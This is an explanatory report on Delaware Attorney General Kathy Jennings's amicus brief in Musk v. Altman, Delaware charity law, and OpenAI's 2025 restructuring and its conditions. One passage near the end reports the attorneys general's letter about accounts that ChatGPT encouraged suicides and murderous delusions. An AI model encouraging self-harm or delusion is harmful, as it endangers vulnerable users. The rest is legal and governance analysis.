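# Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings's Amicus Brief in Musk v. Altman

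## Why does Delaware's attorney general have a say over OpenAI?

On December 30, 2024, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, filed an amicus brief in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit in California federal court against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. An amicus brief is a filing that someone outside a lawsuit submits to inform the court. Musk wanted a preliminary injunction, a court order that would block OpenAI's planned change of corporate form until the judge decided the case. Jennings told the judge that her office was reviewing the plan and had authority over OpenAI's charitable assets, but she did not back Musk's request.

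Delaware is involved because it is where the founders incorporated the charity that sat at the top of OpenAI's structure, although OpenAI does its work in California and Musk sued there.

### A charity with a company underneath

Sam Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. Its certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state, dedicated its property "irrevocably" to its stated purposes and barred any of its income or assets from going to private persons. A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations set out this history in its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), addressed to California's attorney general. The original purpose was to fund AI research and, where applicable, to release the technology as open source. An amended certificate in 2020 dropped the open-source language and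 stated the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which the petition quotes from Jennings's brief. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter against the restructuring by Page Hedley, Sunny Gandhi, Nathan Calvin and colleagues. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders thought they needed billions, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors while the nonprofit's board kept control. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Under the subsidiary's operating agreement, quoted in Frazier's *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters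 to AI Development* (2025), the company's duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In May 2023 Altman described these arrangements to a Senate subcommittee as safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

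These safeguards may not have worked well. The petitioners called the cap "preposterously high". Relying on press accounts of a contract that is not fully public, they put the nonprofit's share of profits at 2 percent until Microsoft, the largest investor, reached a cap of about $92 billion. When the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, pressure from Microsoft and the staff brought him back within days. The board had the legal power to run the company, but it was much less clear whether it could use that power against the people who supplied the money and labor.

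### The 2024 plan

Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* reports that by the fall of 2024 OpenAI had promised new investors that it would become a for-profit within two years or let them have their money back. On December 27, three days before Jennings filed her brief, OpenAI published its plan. The for-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisors, and would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science.

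The charity would survive, and would probably be very rich, but it would no longer be in charge. OpenAI said it wanted the change because its board could not directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. *Not for Private Gain* answers that the board could already consider those interests whenever doing so served the charitable purpose, and was barred only from favoring them at the purpose's expense.

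Published accounts differ on which entity OpenAI planned to convert, and Delaware law treats converting the nonprofit very differently from converting its subsidiary. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) dates her review to news that OpenAI meant to convert the nonprofit itself into a PBC. The plan announced in December left the nonprofit in place and converted the subsidiary.

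### Whom the directors answer to

Directors of a charity must put its charitable purpose first. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation work for the stockholders, and may weigh the interests of employees or the public only as far as that helps stockholders financially. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires PBC directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter.

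The same subchapter limits who can enforce that balance. A PBC director owes no duty to people based on their interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth of stock if that is less. At the $300 billion valuation reported for OpenAI in early 2025, 2 percent would have been worth $6 billion.

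Delaware law requires PBC directors to balance other interests with those of stockholders, so *Not for Private Gain* goes too far when it concludes that the restructuring would hand control to an entity with "legal duties to prioritize shareholder returns." The Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that hears corporate disputes, applied this requirement in July 2026 in a case about MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students. MPower was short of cash and had accepted a rescue from two lenders on terms that could raise their stake from about 25 percent to about 85 percent. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better offer. Under a rule known as *Revlon*, directors of a conventional corporation must seek the best price reasonably available when control changes hands. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that the rule cannot govern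 PBC directors because of this balancing requirement, and he dismissed the suit (law firm Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction*, 2026).

PBC directors are therefore more independent of their stockholders than the open letter's conclusion implies. But the letter's narrower complaint about enforcement is correct. If a PBC's board neglects the public benefit, no member of the public can sue, and the stockholders who can may have little reason to.

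### Why the job falls to an attorney general

Corporate law relies mostly on owners to police directors, but a charity has no owners. Its donors are in a weak position. "Once the money is handed over, that's it," Brian Quinn, a law professor at Boston College, said in *Elon Musk's chances against OpenAI look grim* (Hetzner, 2024). The people a charity exists to help are usually too numerous and too loosely defined as a group to sue for themselves.

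The attorney general's role in protecting charities comes from English law. Courts of chancery began enforcing charitable trusts in the fifteenth century, and the attorney general, who at first brought only occasional cases, gradually became the main guardian of charitable property, according to *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021), a handbook from the National Association of Attorneys General. After the Revolution, American courts resisted enforcing charitable trusts until the US Supreme Court held in *Vidal v. Girard's Executors* that they were enforceable. State laws vary, but they consistently let the attorney general protect assets dedicated to charity. Lawyers call this role *parens patriae*, from the old view of the sovereign as father of the country, and Brody writes in the *Indiana Law Journal* that basically every state attorney general has it.

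In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation names all of humanity as its beneficiary, so the attorney general represents everyone in matters concerning the charity, though only Delaware voters elect her.

### *Oberly v. Kirby*

The fullest statement of what that means is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case that the attorney general lost.

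By 1985, about 80 percent of the assets of the F.M. Kirby Foundation, a Delaware charity, were shares in one company, Alleghany. Federal tax law gave the foundation until 1986 to sell most of them. It swapped some 1.1 million Alleghany shares for about 2.1 million American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Fred Kirby was both chairman of Alleghany and president of the foundation's board, and all four of the foundation's directors owned Alleghany stock. Nobody hired an investment bank to review the deal on the foundation's behalf. When the Kirby siblings went to court over control of the foundation, Attorney General Charles Oberly joined the case on behalf of the public beneficiaries and challenged the swap.

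Oberly wanted the court to apply trust law, which almost entirely forbids self-dealing by trustees. The justices refused, reasoning that a founder who sets up a charitable corporation instead of a trust has chosen the more flexible rules of corporate law, and that courts should respect that choice. As with any other corporation, judges will not second-guess decisions that are valid on their face just because they look unwise.

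But the court held that those who control a charitable corporation also owe it "a special duty", not found in ordinary corporate law, to further its charitable purpose and protect its property. Any action they take that is a "palpable and identifiable threat" to that purpose, or that puts the property at risk, is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers. The beneficiaries take the place of stockholders, and the attorney general must represent them. If directors have a personal interest in a deal and no independent committee has approved it, the attorney general has the power and the duty to challenge it in court when it looks harmful to the charity. The directors must then prove that the price and their own conduct were entirely fair. An attorney general who does nothing in effect ratifies the deal.

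According to the brief's footnotes, the attorney general keeps "some leeway" to challenge the deal even if independent directors approve it, but the burden of proof then shifts to the state. Courts can also remove a disloyal director. Even the stricter law of trusts would not give unreviewable power to approve or cancel a deal to the attorney general, who represents the beneficiaries but is not one of them.

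Oberly lost on the facts. The foundation had to sell, every other buyer would have wanted a discount, and it got the market price.

Both sides of the OpenAI dispute can draw on *Oberly*. The Kirby swap exchanged one portfolio of securities for another, and the court saw no substantial effect on the foundation's business, which was to hold investments and give away the profits. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, was going to exchange control of the technology for stock. *Not for Private Gain* relies on *Oberly* to argue that this threatened the charitable purpose itself, so no price could make up for it. The letter also cites a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the attorney general sued to stop the Hershey charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in Hershey Foods, and the court thought even a premium for control would be inadequate. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because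 it concerned a trust in another state and the *Oberly* court declined to apply trust rules to Delaware's charitable corporations. OpenAI could say that the mission needed more capital than the old structure could attract, which sounds like a judgment courts leave to directors. A Delaware judge would have had to decide whether giving up control was a debatable choice or a threat to the charitable purpose, and *Oberly* does not define the boundary between them.

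### No approval required, but a lawsuit to fear

Delaware's corporation statute also sets some limits. Its merger provisions do not authorize a charitable corporation to merge into a stock corporation if its charitable status "would thereby be lost or impaired." The same condition applies to mergers into a limited liability company and conversions into another kind of entity. Under the PBC subchapter, a nonprofit corporation without stock may not merge with a PBC at all.

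These rules would have been a serious obstacle to turning the nonprofit itself into a PBC. They do not obviously apply to the December plan, under which the subsidiary changed form and the nonprofit kept its charitable status. That plan looks more like an exchange of assets, and the rules for that are looser. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter, a corporation can sell or exchange substantially all of its property by a vote of its governing body and of any members entitled to vote. That section does not mention the attorney general. Another section of the subchapter does, requiring anyone who asks the court to dissolve a two-party joint venture to send the attorney general a copy of the petition within a week if the corporation is a charity.

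OpenAI could proceed without Jennings's approval, but if she sued, it would have to beat her in court. In practice, her power to sue may be close to a veto, because investors with billions of dollars at stake do not want to own shares in a company whose structure a judge might later undo. *Oberly* refers expressly to an attorney general seeking an injunction or the reversal of a tainted deal.

That threat gives the office leverage when it asks for documents and explanations or negotiates. In OpenAI's case, Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial advisor, Moelis & Company, to analyze the transaction, and she later described "a long and intensive negotiation." If talks fail, the office can go to the Delaware Court of Chancery. It did so in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, a 1979 case in which the attorney general and the administrator of Howard Hughes's estate sued together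 to settle who should control the medical charity Hughes had founded.

Delaware's courts also expect the attorney general to appear in cases that other people bring. In *Trustees of New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952), a dispute over whether trustees could sell charitable land, the Delaware Supreme Court began from the general rule that the attorney general is a necessary party to a suit over a charitable trust.

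### California's separate claim

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had his own authority, independent of Delaware's, based on where a charity keeps its assets and does its work. A California statute gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts in the state and protecting their assets. OpenAI, Inc. has its headquarters in California, registered to do business there in January 2016, and joined the state's Registry of Charitable Trusts in 2017. *Petition for Attorney General Action* cites *Lidow v. Superior Court*, a 2012 California appeals court decision, to support the claim that the state can protect the charitable assets of a nonprofit incorporated elsewhere in circumstances like these.

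The petitioners wanted Bonta to sue, which gave them a reason to play down Delaware, with which they said OpenAI had "little to no contact." But both states can claim authority, Delaware because the charity was incorporated there and California because of its property and operations there, and the two offices coordinated their reviews. Their legal vocabulary differs. The petitioners read California's cases to mean that a charitable corporation's assets are held in a charitable trust, a legal duty to use given property for a charitable purpose, whereas *Oberly* starts from corporate law and adds a special duty.

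### The letter of October 2024

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, with a letter to OpenAI's lawyers. She cited reports that OpenAI was contemplating a conversion and said that, if the reports were true, her office should have the chance to "review the terms of any such transaction prior to its consummation." She added that OpenAI's beneficiaries had an interest in ensuring that "charitable assets are not transferred to private interests without ..." The timing made sense because her main power is to sue, and it is easier to change a deal before it closes than to persuade a judge to unwind it.

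OpenAI told Axios that it had received the letter and looked forward to continuing the discussion. Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit's board, said that under any new structure the nonprofit would still "exist and thrive" and would get full value for its stake in the for-profit, but he did not promise that the nonprofit would stay in control.

There were reasons to doubt that Jennings would push very hard. Axios noted that Delaware has a reputation for being fairly hands-off with nonprofits and businesses, and that legal experts expected OpenAI to find a way to proceed. Frazier argues that state attorneys general no longer have the resources or the political will to hold companies accountable, and wants Congress to charter the leading AI labs instead. Oberly had made a similar complaint to the Delaware Supreme Court three decades earlier, arguing that it was unfair to leave a charity's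 beneficiaries dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official." The justices replied that Delaware law nevertheless put the burden on him.

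## What did the brief tell the court, and what effect did it have?

### Musk's request for an injunction

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in Oakland, California, on August 5, 2024. An amended complaint in November brought the total to 26 claims. It added Musk's AI company xAI and former OpenAI board member Shivon Zilis as plaintiffs. It also added several defendants, including Microsoft and Bonta, who had not responded when Musk tried to enlist him as a plaintiff. Musk's main grievance was that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to fund a charity and then built a for-profit business with it.

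On November 29 he asked for a preliminary injunction. In Toberoff & Associates' *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024), his lawyers sought an order that would stop the defendants, until the case ended, from:

1. making or enforcing agreements with investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors, such as xAI;
2. sharing directors with Microsoft, or benefiting from confidential information that shared directors had obtained;
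3. taking any step toward converting the nonprofit to a for-profit, or transferring important assets, including intellectual property;
4. having the nonprofit do business with any company in which a defendant had a material financial interest.

Jennings's review overlapped mainly with the third request. OpenAI's plan, published four weeks later, would keep the nonprofit, so it differed slightly from the conversion Musk described, but the ban on transferring assets would probably have blocked it anyway.

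To justify the third request, Musk's lawyers argued that his donations came with conditions. In September 2017, when Altman and Brockman were discussing a for-profit structure, Musk emailed them that he would stop giving money unless they committed to staying a nonprofit. According to the motion, they agreed, and he gave at least another $10.275 million. The lawyers said this exchange created a contract or a charitable trust, and that a donor could enforce either one. They relied on a California case in which the court let a donor sue over the conditions of a $1 million gift for a professorship at UCLA's medical school. UCLA had accepted those conditions along with the money, but the evidence for Musk's conditions was spread across emails.

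The lawyers also warned that a finished restructuring would be very hard to unwind. They cited Sunwest Management, a $1.2 billion business with 1,200 investors, whose collapse took a federal court in Oregon nearly ten years and $155 million to sort out.

The plaintiffs wanted the judge to apply California law, arguing that OpenAI was in practice a California charity even though it was incorporated in Delaware. A federal judge might therefore have frozen the restructuring of a Delaware charity in a case where California's attorney general was a party but Delaware's was not.

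### What Jennings told the judge

Accounts differ on whether Jennings filed the brief on December 29 or December 30. Reuters' *Musk asks state AGs to auction OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring* gives December 29, a Sunday. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported the news on January 2.

Jennings told the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, that she was reviewing the restructuring on the public's behalf and was still in talks with OpenAI. She had reached no conclusions and took "no position on the propriety of a preliminary injunction." Her review would consider whether the charitable purpose of OpenAI's assets would be lost or impaired, whether the new for-profit would keep to that purpose, and whether the directors were meeting their duties. Where the law required it, she would also examine whether the deal was entirely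 fair to the charity. These tests come from Delaware law, and she quoted *Oberly* to support them. If the plan failed them, she would ask OpenAI to change the terms or, if necessary, seek her own injunction in court.

She also pointed out that an order blocking the deal could affect the public as much as the deal itself, and said her office was well placed to judge what would serve the charity's beneficiaries.

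Some accounts make the brief sound more hostile to OpenAI than it was. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, Jennings and Bonta "filed court papers challenging the proposed business structure," though not to stop it. Jennings's brief did not challenge anything, and Bonta, whom Musk had brought into the case, asked the judge to remove him from it. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, who study nonprofit law at UCLA, write that Jennings committed to protecting "OpenAI's mission and its obligations to the public." She used those words to describe what she would do if she found the plan inconsistent with that mission and those obligations.

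Chan Loui and Horwitz had already argued that a nonprofit can abandon its purpose only if a court finds that the purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and that the replacement must be as close to the original as possible. Grants for health care, education and science seemed to them far from the purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. Chan Loui later understood OpenAI's position to be that its purpose would not change. OpenAI believed that it had to build AGI before less responsible developers did and that the restructuring would bring in the capital to do so, an argument that Jennings left open.

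### Why a regulator might stay neutral

Her reasons for staying neutral can only be inferred. OpenAI had published its plan only three days before, and the nonprofit's shares did not yet have a price. Supporting the injunction would have committed her before she saw the terms, and on the side of a competitor. If she had opposed it, OpenAI could have quoted her later if she decided to sue. By describing her review instead, she told the judge that an official with clear authority was examining the deal. She also put a threat to sue on the public record, where OpenAI's investors could read it.

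The brief's neutrality could still help OpenAI. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University quoted by Reuters, said the brief "should definitely undercut a judge's willingness to enjoin" the deal. If Delaware's attorney general is already reviewing the deal, a judge has less reason to intervene at a rival's request.

Jennings gave neither side a legal argument, but the federal government made one Musk could use. On January 10 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement about Musk's claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had illegally shared board members. They took no position on the facts, according to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* (2025), but argued that the companies could not defeat the claim just by saying that the overlap had ended.

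Encode, a youth-led AI safety group, did take a side. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), dated December 27, supported Musk's third request and none of the others. Like Jennings, Encode quoted *Oberly*, but it argued that the nonprofit's control over AGI was a charitable asset that the board should not sell at any price. It cited an October 2022 text message in which Altman said the existing structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety." The restructuring would end that power. OpenAI had also publicly promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Encode doubted that a company with investors to repay could honor that promise. A PBC's directors could lawfully give the promise some weight, but it is hard to imagine their stockholders accepting it.

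Gonzalez Rogers accepted both briefs. She later rejected a brief from former OpenAI employees because it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions.

### Musk's reply

Musk's lawyers answered Jennings in early January. As Mealey's reported in *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025), they welcomed the review but called it late, said Delaware had already "dropped the regulatory ball," and argued that it could not protect the plaintiffs' own interests.

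The complaint about lateness is weak if it refers to the 2024 restructuring. Jennings wrote to OpenAI's lawyers seven weeks before Musk filed his motion, in a letter that Axios reported on in October. The complaint is stronger if it refers to 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary, because there is no public sign that Delaware objected then. But Musk also waited until 2024 to bring this suit, although by his own account he was arguing with Altman and Brockman about a for-profit structure in 2017.

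Whether Delaware had failed to act depends on what it should have done. Delaware law allows a charity to own a business, and the duty to sue under *Oberly* concerns particular deals. Musk could fairly say that the nonprofit's control over the subsidiary had been weakening for years, most visibly when Altman returned in November 2023, but not that Delaware had failed to deal with a plan OpenAI had only just published. In October 2025, the Delaware Attorney General (2025) said that she and Bonta had prompted OpenAI's decision to change the plan.

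Musk was right that Jennings could not protect him. His lawyers pointed out that he, Zilis and xAI were not citizens of Delaware, and that the state had no special competence in federal law. Jennings represented the charity's beneficiaries, so neither a competitor short of investors nor a donor who felt cheated could expect her to press his claim. This matters a great deal for Musk's first two requests, which were about antitrust law. In the third, he claimed to speak for the public, and his motion ended by saying that OpenAI's conduct "betrays not just Musk, but us all," so her inability to represent him matters less there.

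On January 7, according to Reuters, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff wrote to Jennings and Bonta asking them to make OpenAI put its charitable assets up for competitive bidding, so that the market would set their value. OpenAI called this "lawfare."

### The hearing and the $97.4 billion bid

At a three-hour hearing on February 4, Gonzalez Rogers criticized Musk's filings as vague and overly broad and indicated she would probably deny the injunction. She also said that "something is going to trial in this case," according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025).

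Six days later a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.375 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. Musk promised to withdraw the offer if OpenAI gave up the conversion. OpenAI rejected the bid and submitted the offer letter to the judge, arguing that Musk could not claim that the assets must stay in the charity while trying to buy them himself. His lawyers called the offer "entirely irrelevant" to the injunction.

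The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can believe that a charity should not sell but should get the best price if it does. The bid gave both attorneys general a figure to compare with whatever OpenAI proposed to pay the nonprofit. But it also made Musk a potential buyer of the assets he said he was protecting, which hurt him later in California.

### The order of March 4, 2025

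Gonzalez Rogers denied all four requests in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), applying the usual four-factor test. Plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win at trial, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, that the balance of equities (fairness between the two sides) favors them, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Federal courts in California sometimes accept "serious questions" about the merits instead of likely success if the balance of hardships tips sharply toward the plaintiff.

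Three of the requests failed fairly easily. For the alleged boycott of xAI, the plaintiffs relied mostly on newspaper articles and could not produce a statement from any investor, and xAI had raised more than $11 billion. On the claim about shared directors, the judge held that the plaintiffs lacked standing (the legal right to bring the claim) because those directors had left before Musk made it. She did not mention the federal government's statement in reaching this result. Musk and Zilis also lacked standing on self-dealing, because California law limits such suits to current insiders, the attorney general and anyone the attorney general authorizes.

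The conversion request was much closer, and the judge called Musk's chance of success "a toss-up." Nobody disputed that Musk had given more than $44 million, but no contract or gift agreement set out any terms. In 2015 Altman described his plan for a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world," and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In the 2017 argument Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The judge found these emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence it had solicited the donations on those terms. But OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit.

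That decided the matter, because the judge thought the other three factors depended on the first. If a charitable trust existed, preventing a breach would be in the public interest and the equities would "certainly tip" toward Musk, since Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that using the public's money, meaning donors' tax deductions, to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes irreparable harm, but noted that Musk's bid undermined his claim to have suffered any. Chan Loui found the tax reasoning odd, since OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary would owe tax on any profits and the dispute was about state charity law.

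Gonzalez Rogers offered a trial in the fall of 2025 on the conversion claim, and perhaps the related contract claims, if the parties put everything else on hold. She thought the full case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028. The trial took place in 2026, and a jury rejected Musk's suit that May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

### Did the brief influence her?

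The judge never mentioned Jennings's brief in the order. She refused the injunction, as Jones had predicted, but for a different reason than Jones expected. If she had refused because Delaware was already overseeing OpenAI, she would most naturally have said so when discussing irreparable harm or the public interest. She leaned toward Musk on both, provided that a trust existed. Musk lost because his emails were not strong enough evidence of a trust, and Jennings had offered no view on the emails.

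Nothing in the order shows that the brief helped defeat the injunction, so any claim that it did would be a guess. The brief may still have made Gonzalez Rogers more comfortable letting OpenAI proceed until trial, since judges do not cite everything that influences them.

The judge's possible influence on the attorneys general drew more discussion than the brief's influence on the court. Two days after the order, in 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, host Rob Wiblin asked Chan Loui whether Gonzalez Rogers had written so forcefully to get the attention of the attorneys general. Chan Loui called this "a very plausible reading." In their view, the judge was sympathetic to the case against the conversion but unsure that Musk was the right person to bring it, while the attorneys general clearly had the right to. Chan Loui added that if the attorneys general did nothing, the court might be able to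 let another private party with a special interest in the charity argue the public's case, though courts rarely do this.

The text of the order better fits a narrower reading, in which any signal to Delaware was very faint. In a footnote, the judge accepted Musk's standing on the conversion claim for the purposes of the motion, so the toss-up in her order was whether a trust existed. In all her most favorable remarks about his case, she assumed that it did. She had to address the public interest because it is one of the four factors. She discussed an attorney general's power to sue while explaining the self-dealing statute, which concerns California's attorney general.

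Chan Loui's stronger argument was that OpenAI's assets are charitable because of what its founders promised the public in its certificate of incorporation, regardless of what Musk expected when he donated. The attorneys general could therefore sue without proving anything about Musk's emails, and Jennings would not have had to answer the question on which his motion failed.

Jennings had not yet shown how she would use that advantage. "We haven't heard anything from Delaware for a while," Chan Loui said on the podcast.

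### California turns Musk down

Musk had meanwhile asked Bonta for relator status, which is permission for a private person to sue over a charity in the state's place. It would have given him the standing he lacked to sue over self-dealing. Chan Loui said California very rarely grants it, and that the cases she had seen were mostly disputes about who should hold a government office.

Bonta's office refused on April 14, 2025. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that the request did not serve the public interest of Californians. "It appears, however, that Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use," she continued, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). A relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome. OpenAI sent the refusal to Gonzalez Rogers the next day with its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

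Musk's lawyers said that the office had misunderstood both his complaint and his bid. They wrote that he did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. This is consistent with the promise to withdraw the offer, but it does not fully answer Noble. If the conversion had gone ahead on terms that opened the assets to bidders, Musk would have been bidding for the same assets that the state would have authorized him to sue over on the public's behalf.

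The lawyers also told the judge that the decision was not final and that they might challenge it in state court (MLex, *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice*, 2025). They asked Bonta's office to reconsider. Noble replied in a letter that the law provided no basis for reconsideration and that she was answering only "as a courtesy." OpenAI filed the letter with the court in June, and MLex quoted it in *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

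## What did the state's review change in OpenAI's plan?

On April 17, 2025, three days after Bonta's office turned Musk down, *Not for Private Gain* made a similar case to both attorneys general. Unlike Musk, its signatories were not trying to buy OpenAI. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the Nobel-winning economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, several law professors and ten former OpenAI employees. They gave Jennings and Bonta thirteen questions to put to OpenAI and asked them to stop the December plan and keep the nonprofit in control.

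The signatories' main legal argument, drawn from *Oberly*, was that no price could make up for giving up control. OpenAI answered that it needed the change to keep up with competitors. The signatories replied that the certificate of incorporation commits the nonprofit to making sure AGI benefits humanity, which is different from building it first. Staying competitive serves that purpose only if humanity would be better off with OpenAI in the lead than with one of its rivals. They argued that OpenAI differed from its rivals mainly in its legal duty to the public, which the plan would remove. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

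They also found that OpenAI had explained that investors disliked its unfamiliar profit caps, but not why a simpler capital structure required the nonprofit to give up control. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced a plan that dropped the caps and kept the nonprofit in control.

### The reversal of May 5

OpenAI (2025) said on May 5 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The for-profit subsidiary would still become a PBC, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder, and investors' returns would no longer be capped. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies.

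The fullest defense of the revised plan is OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), which its lawyers sent to Bonta ten days later. They wrote that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer ordinary equity, and that those who invested had insisted that it restructure soon. They argued that the charity's assets were mainly its financial interests in the subsidiary, and that nobody had diverted them to private use. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, a foundation that controls the company that makes the Firefox browser.

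The lawyers also complained that the petitioners wanted Bonta to block "a restructuring that is not being contemplated," though OpenAI had dropped the plan only ten days earlier. Because of the reversal, the company did not have to explain to a Delaware judge how giving up control would have served the charitable purpose.

Both sides credit the attorneys general with some part in the reversal. Taylor wrote that the board decided after hearing from civic leaders and holding "constructive dialogue" with the two offices. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Neither side is neutral, since OpenAI still needed both offices not to sue and so had reason to credit them, and Jennings is an elected official describing her own success.

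Musk may deserve some of the credit too. A week after his February bid, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain (2025), the group behind the April letter, pointed this out in its May follow-up. So OpenAI was already considering nonprofit control for a reason unrelated to charity law. Gonzalez Rogers had also just called the charitable trust claim a toss-up and offered an early trial.

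Even so, the attorneys general were probably the most important cause. They could sue without the problems of standing and evidence that Musk faced, and OpenAI's investors had reason to fear such a suit. But neither office had sued or publicly demanded the change, so "prompting" seems about the right word for their role.

In its follow-up letter, the group warned that the victory might do little to protect the mission. A controlling stockholder elects directors but does not run the company, and those directors have duties set by law. In an ordinary PBC, they would have to balance the mission against profit. The nonprofit could fire directors who put profit first, but their replacements would have the same duty. Since the attorneys general supervise the nonprofit and not the PBC, they could protect the mission only as far as the nonprofit could. The group asked for a clause in the PBC's certificate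 of incorporation putting the mission above everything else, and for strong nonprofit powers or some other way to enforce it.

### From May to October

Jennings's office spent the next five months on the new plan, working with its outside lawyers, the investment bank Moelis and Bonta's staff. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she wanted the safety mission to come before the PBC's financial interests, and she wanted the nonprofit to keep control and get fair treatment in both money and access to technology. The office hired Moelis because the state would need its own analysis of the price if the deal ever had to pass *Oberly*'s fairness test. Jennings did not include Moelis's figures in her announcement. OpenAI's board had separate financial advisors.

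In September, Taylor said that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. That month, Jennings and Bonta wrote to the board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. They called the deaths "unacceptable" and said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, according to Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter about the AI industry. This was an ambitious use of charity law because the attorneys general were treating the safety of a commercial product as part of a nonprofit's duty to its beneficiaries. They could do this only while the nonprofit controlled the company that made the product.

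### The conditions

On October 28, 2025, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, a conditional promise not to oppose OpenAI's recapitalization. OpenAI completed the recapitalization the same day.

The first condition concerns control of the PBC. The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. It has these powers through a special class of stock, so it does not need a majority of the shares. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although the nonprofit's fellow shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Removing a director whom the nonprofit supports would be difficult. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held 26 percent of the company at closing and Microsoft about 27 percent. If every share carries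 one vote, the removal would take about 90 percent of the shares the nonprofit does not hold, which would be impossible without Microsoft. New share issues could change that.

The PBC must also have the same mission as the nonprofit and follow the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. The Charter includes the promise Encode had cited, to help a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got." The promise may be hard to enforce, because OpenAI did not write it into the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

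Under the mission-only rule in the certificate, PBC directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This is the largest departure from ordinary PBC law. It grants part of what the May letter asked for, which was that the mission come first in every decision. On other issues, such as lobbying, directors can still weigh the mission against profit.

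Several conditions concern the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who oversee how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It remains a committee of the nonprofit and can require safety measures, including stopping a release, even when a model falls within the company's own published risk limits.

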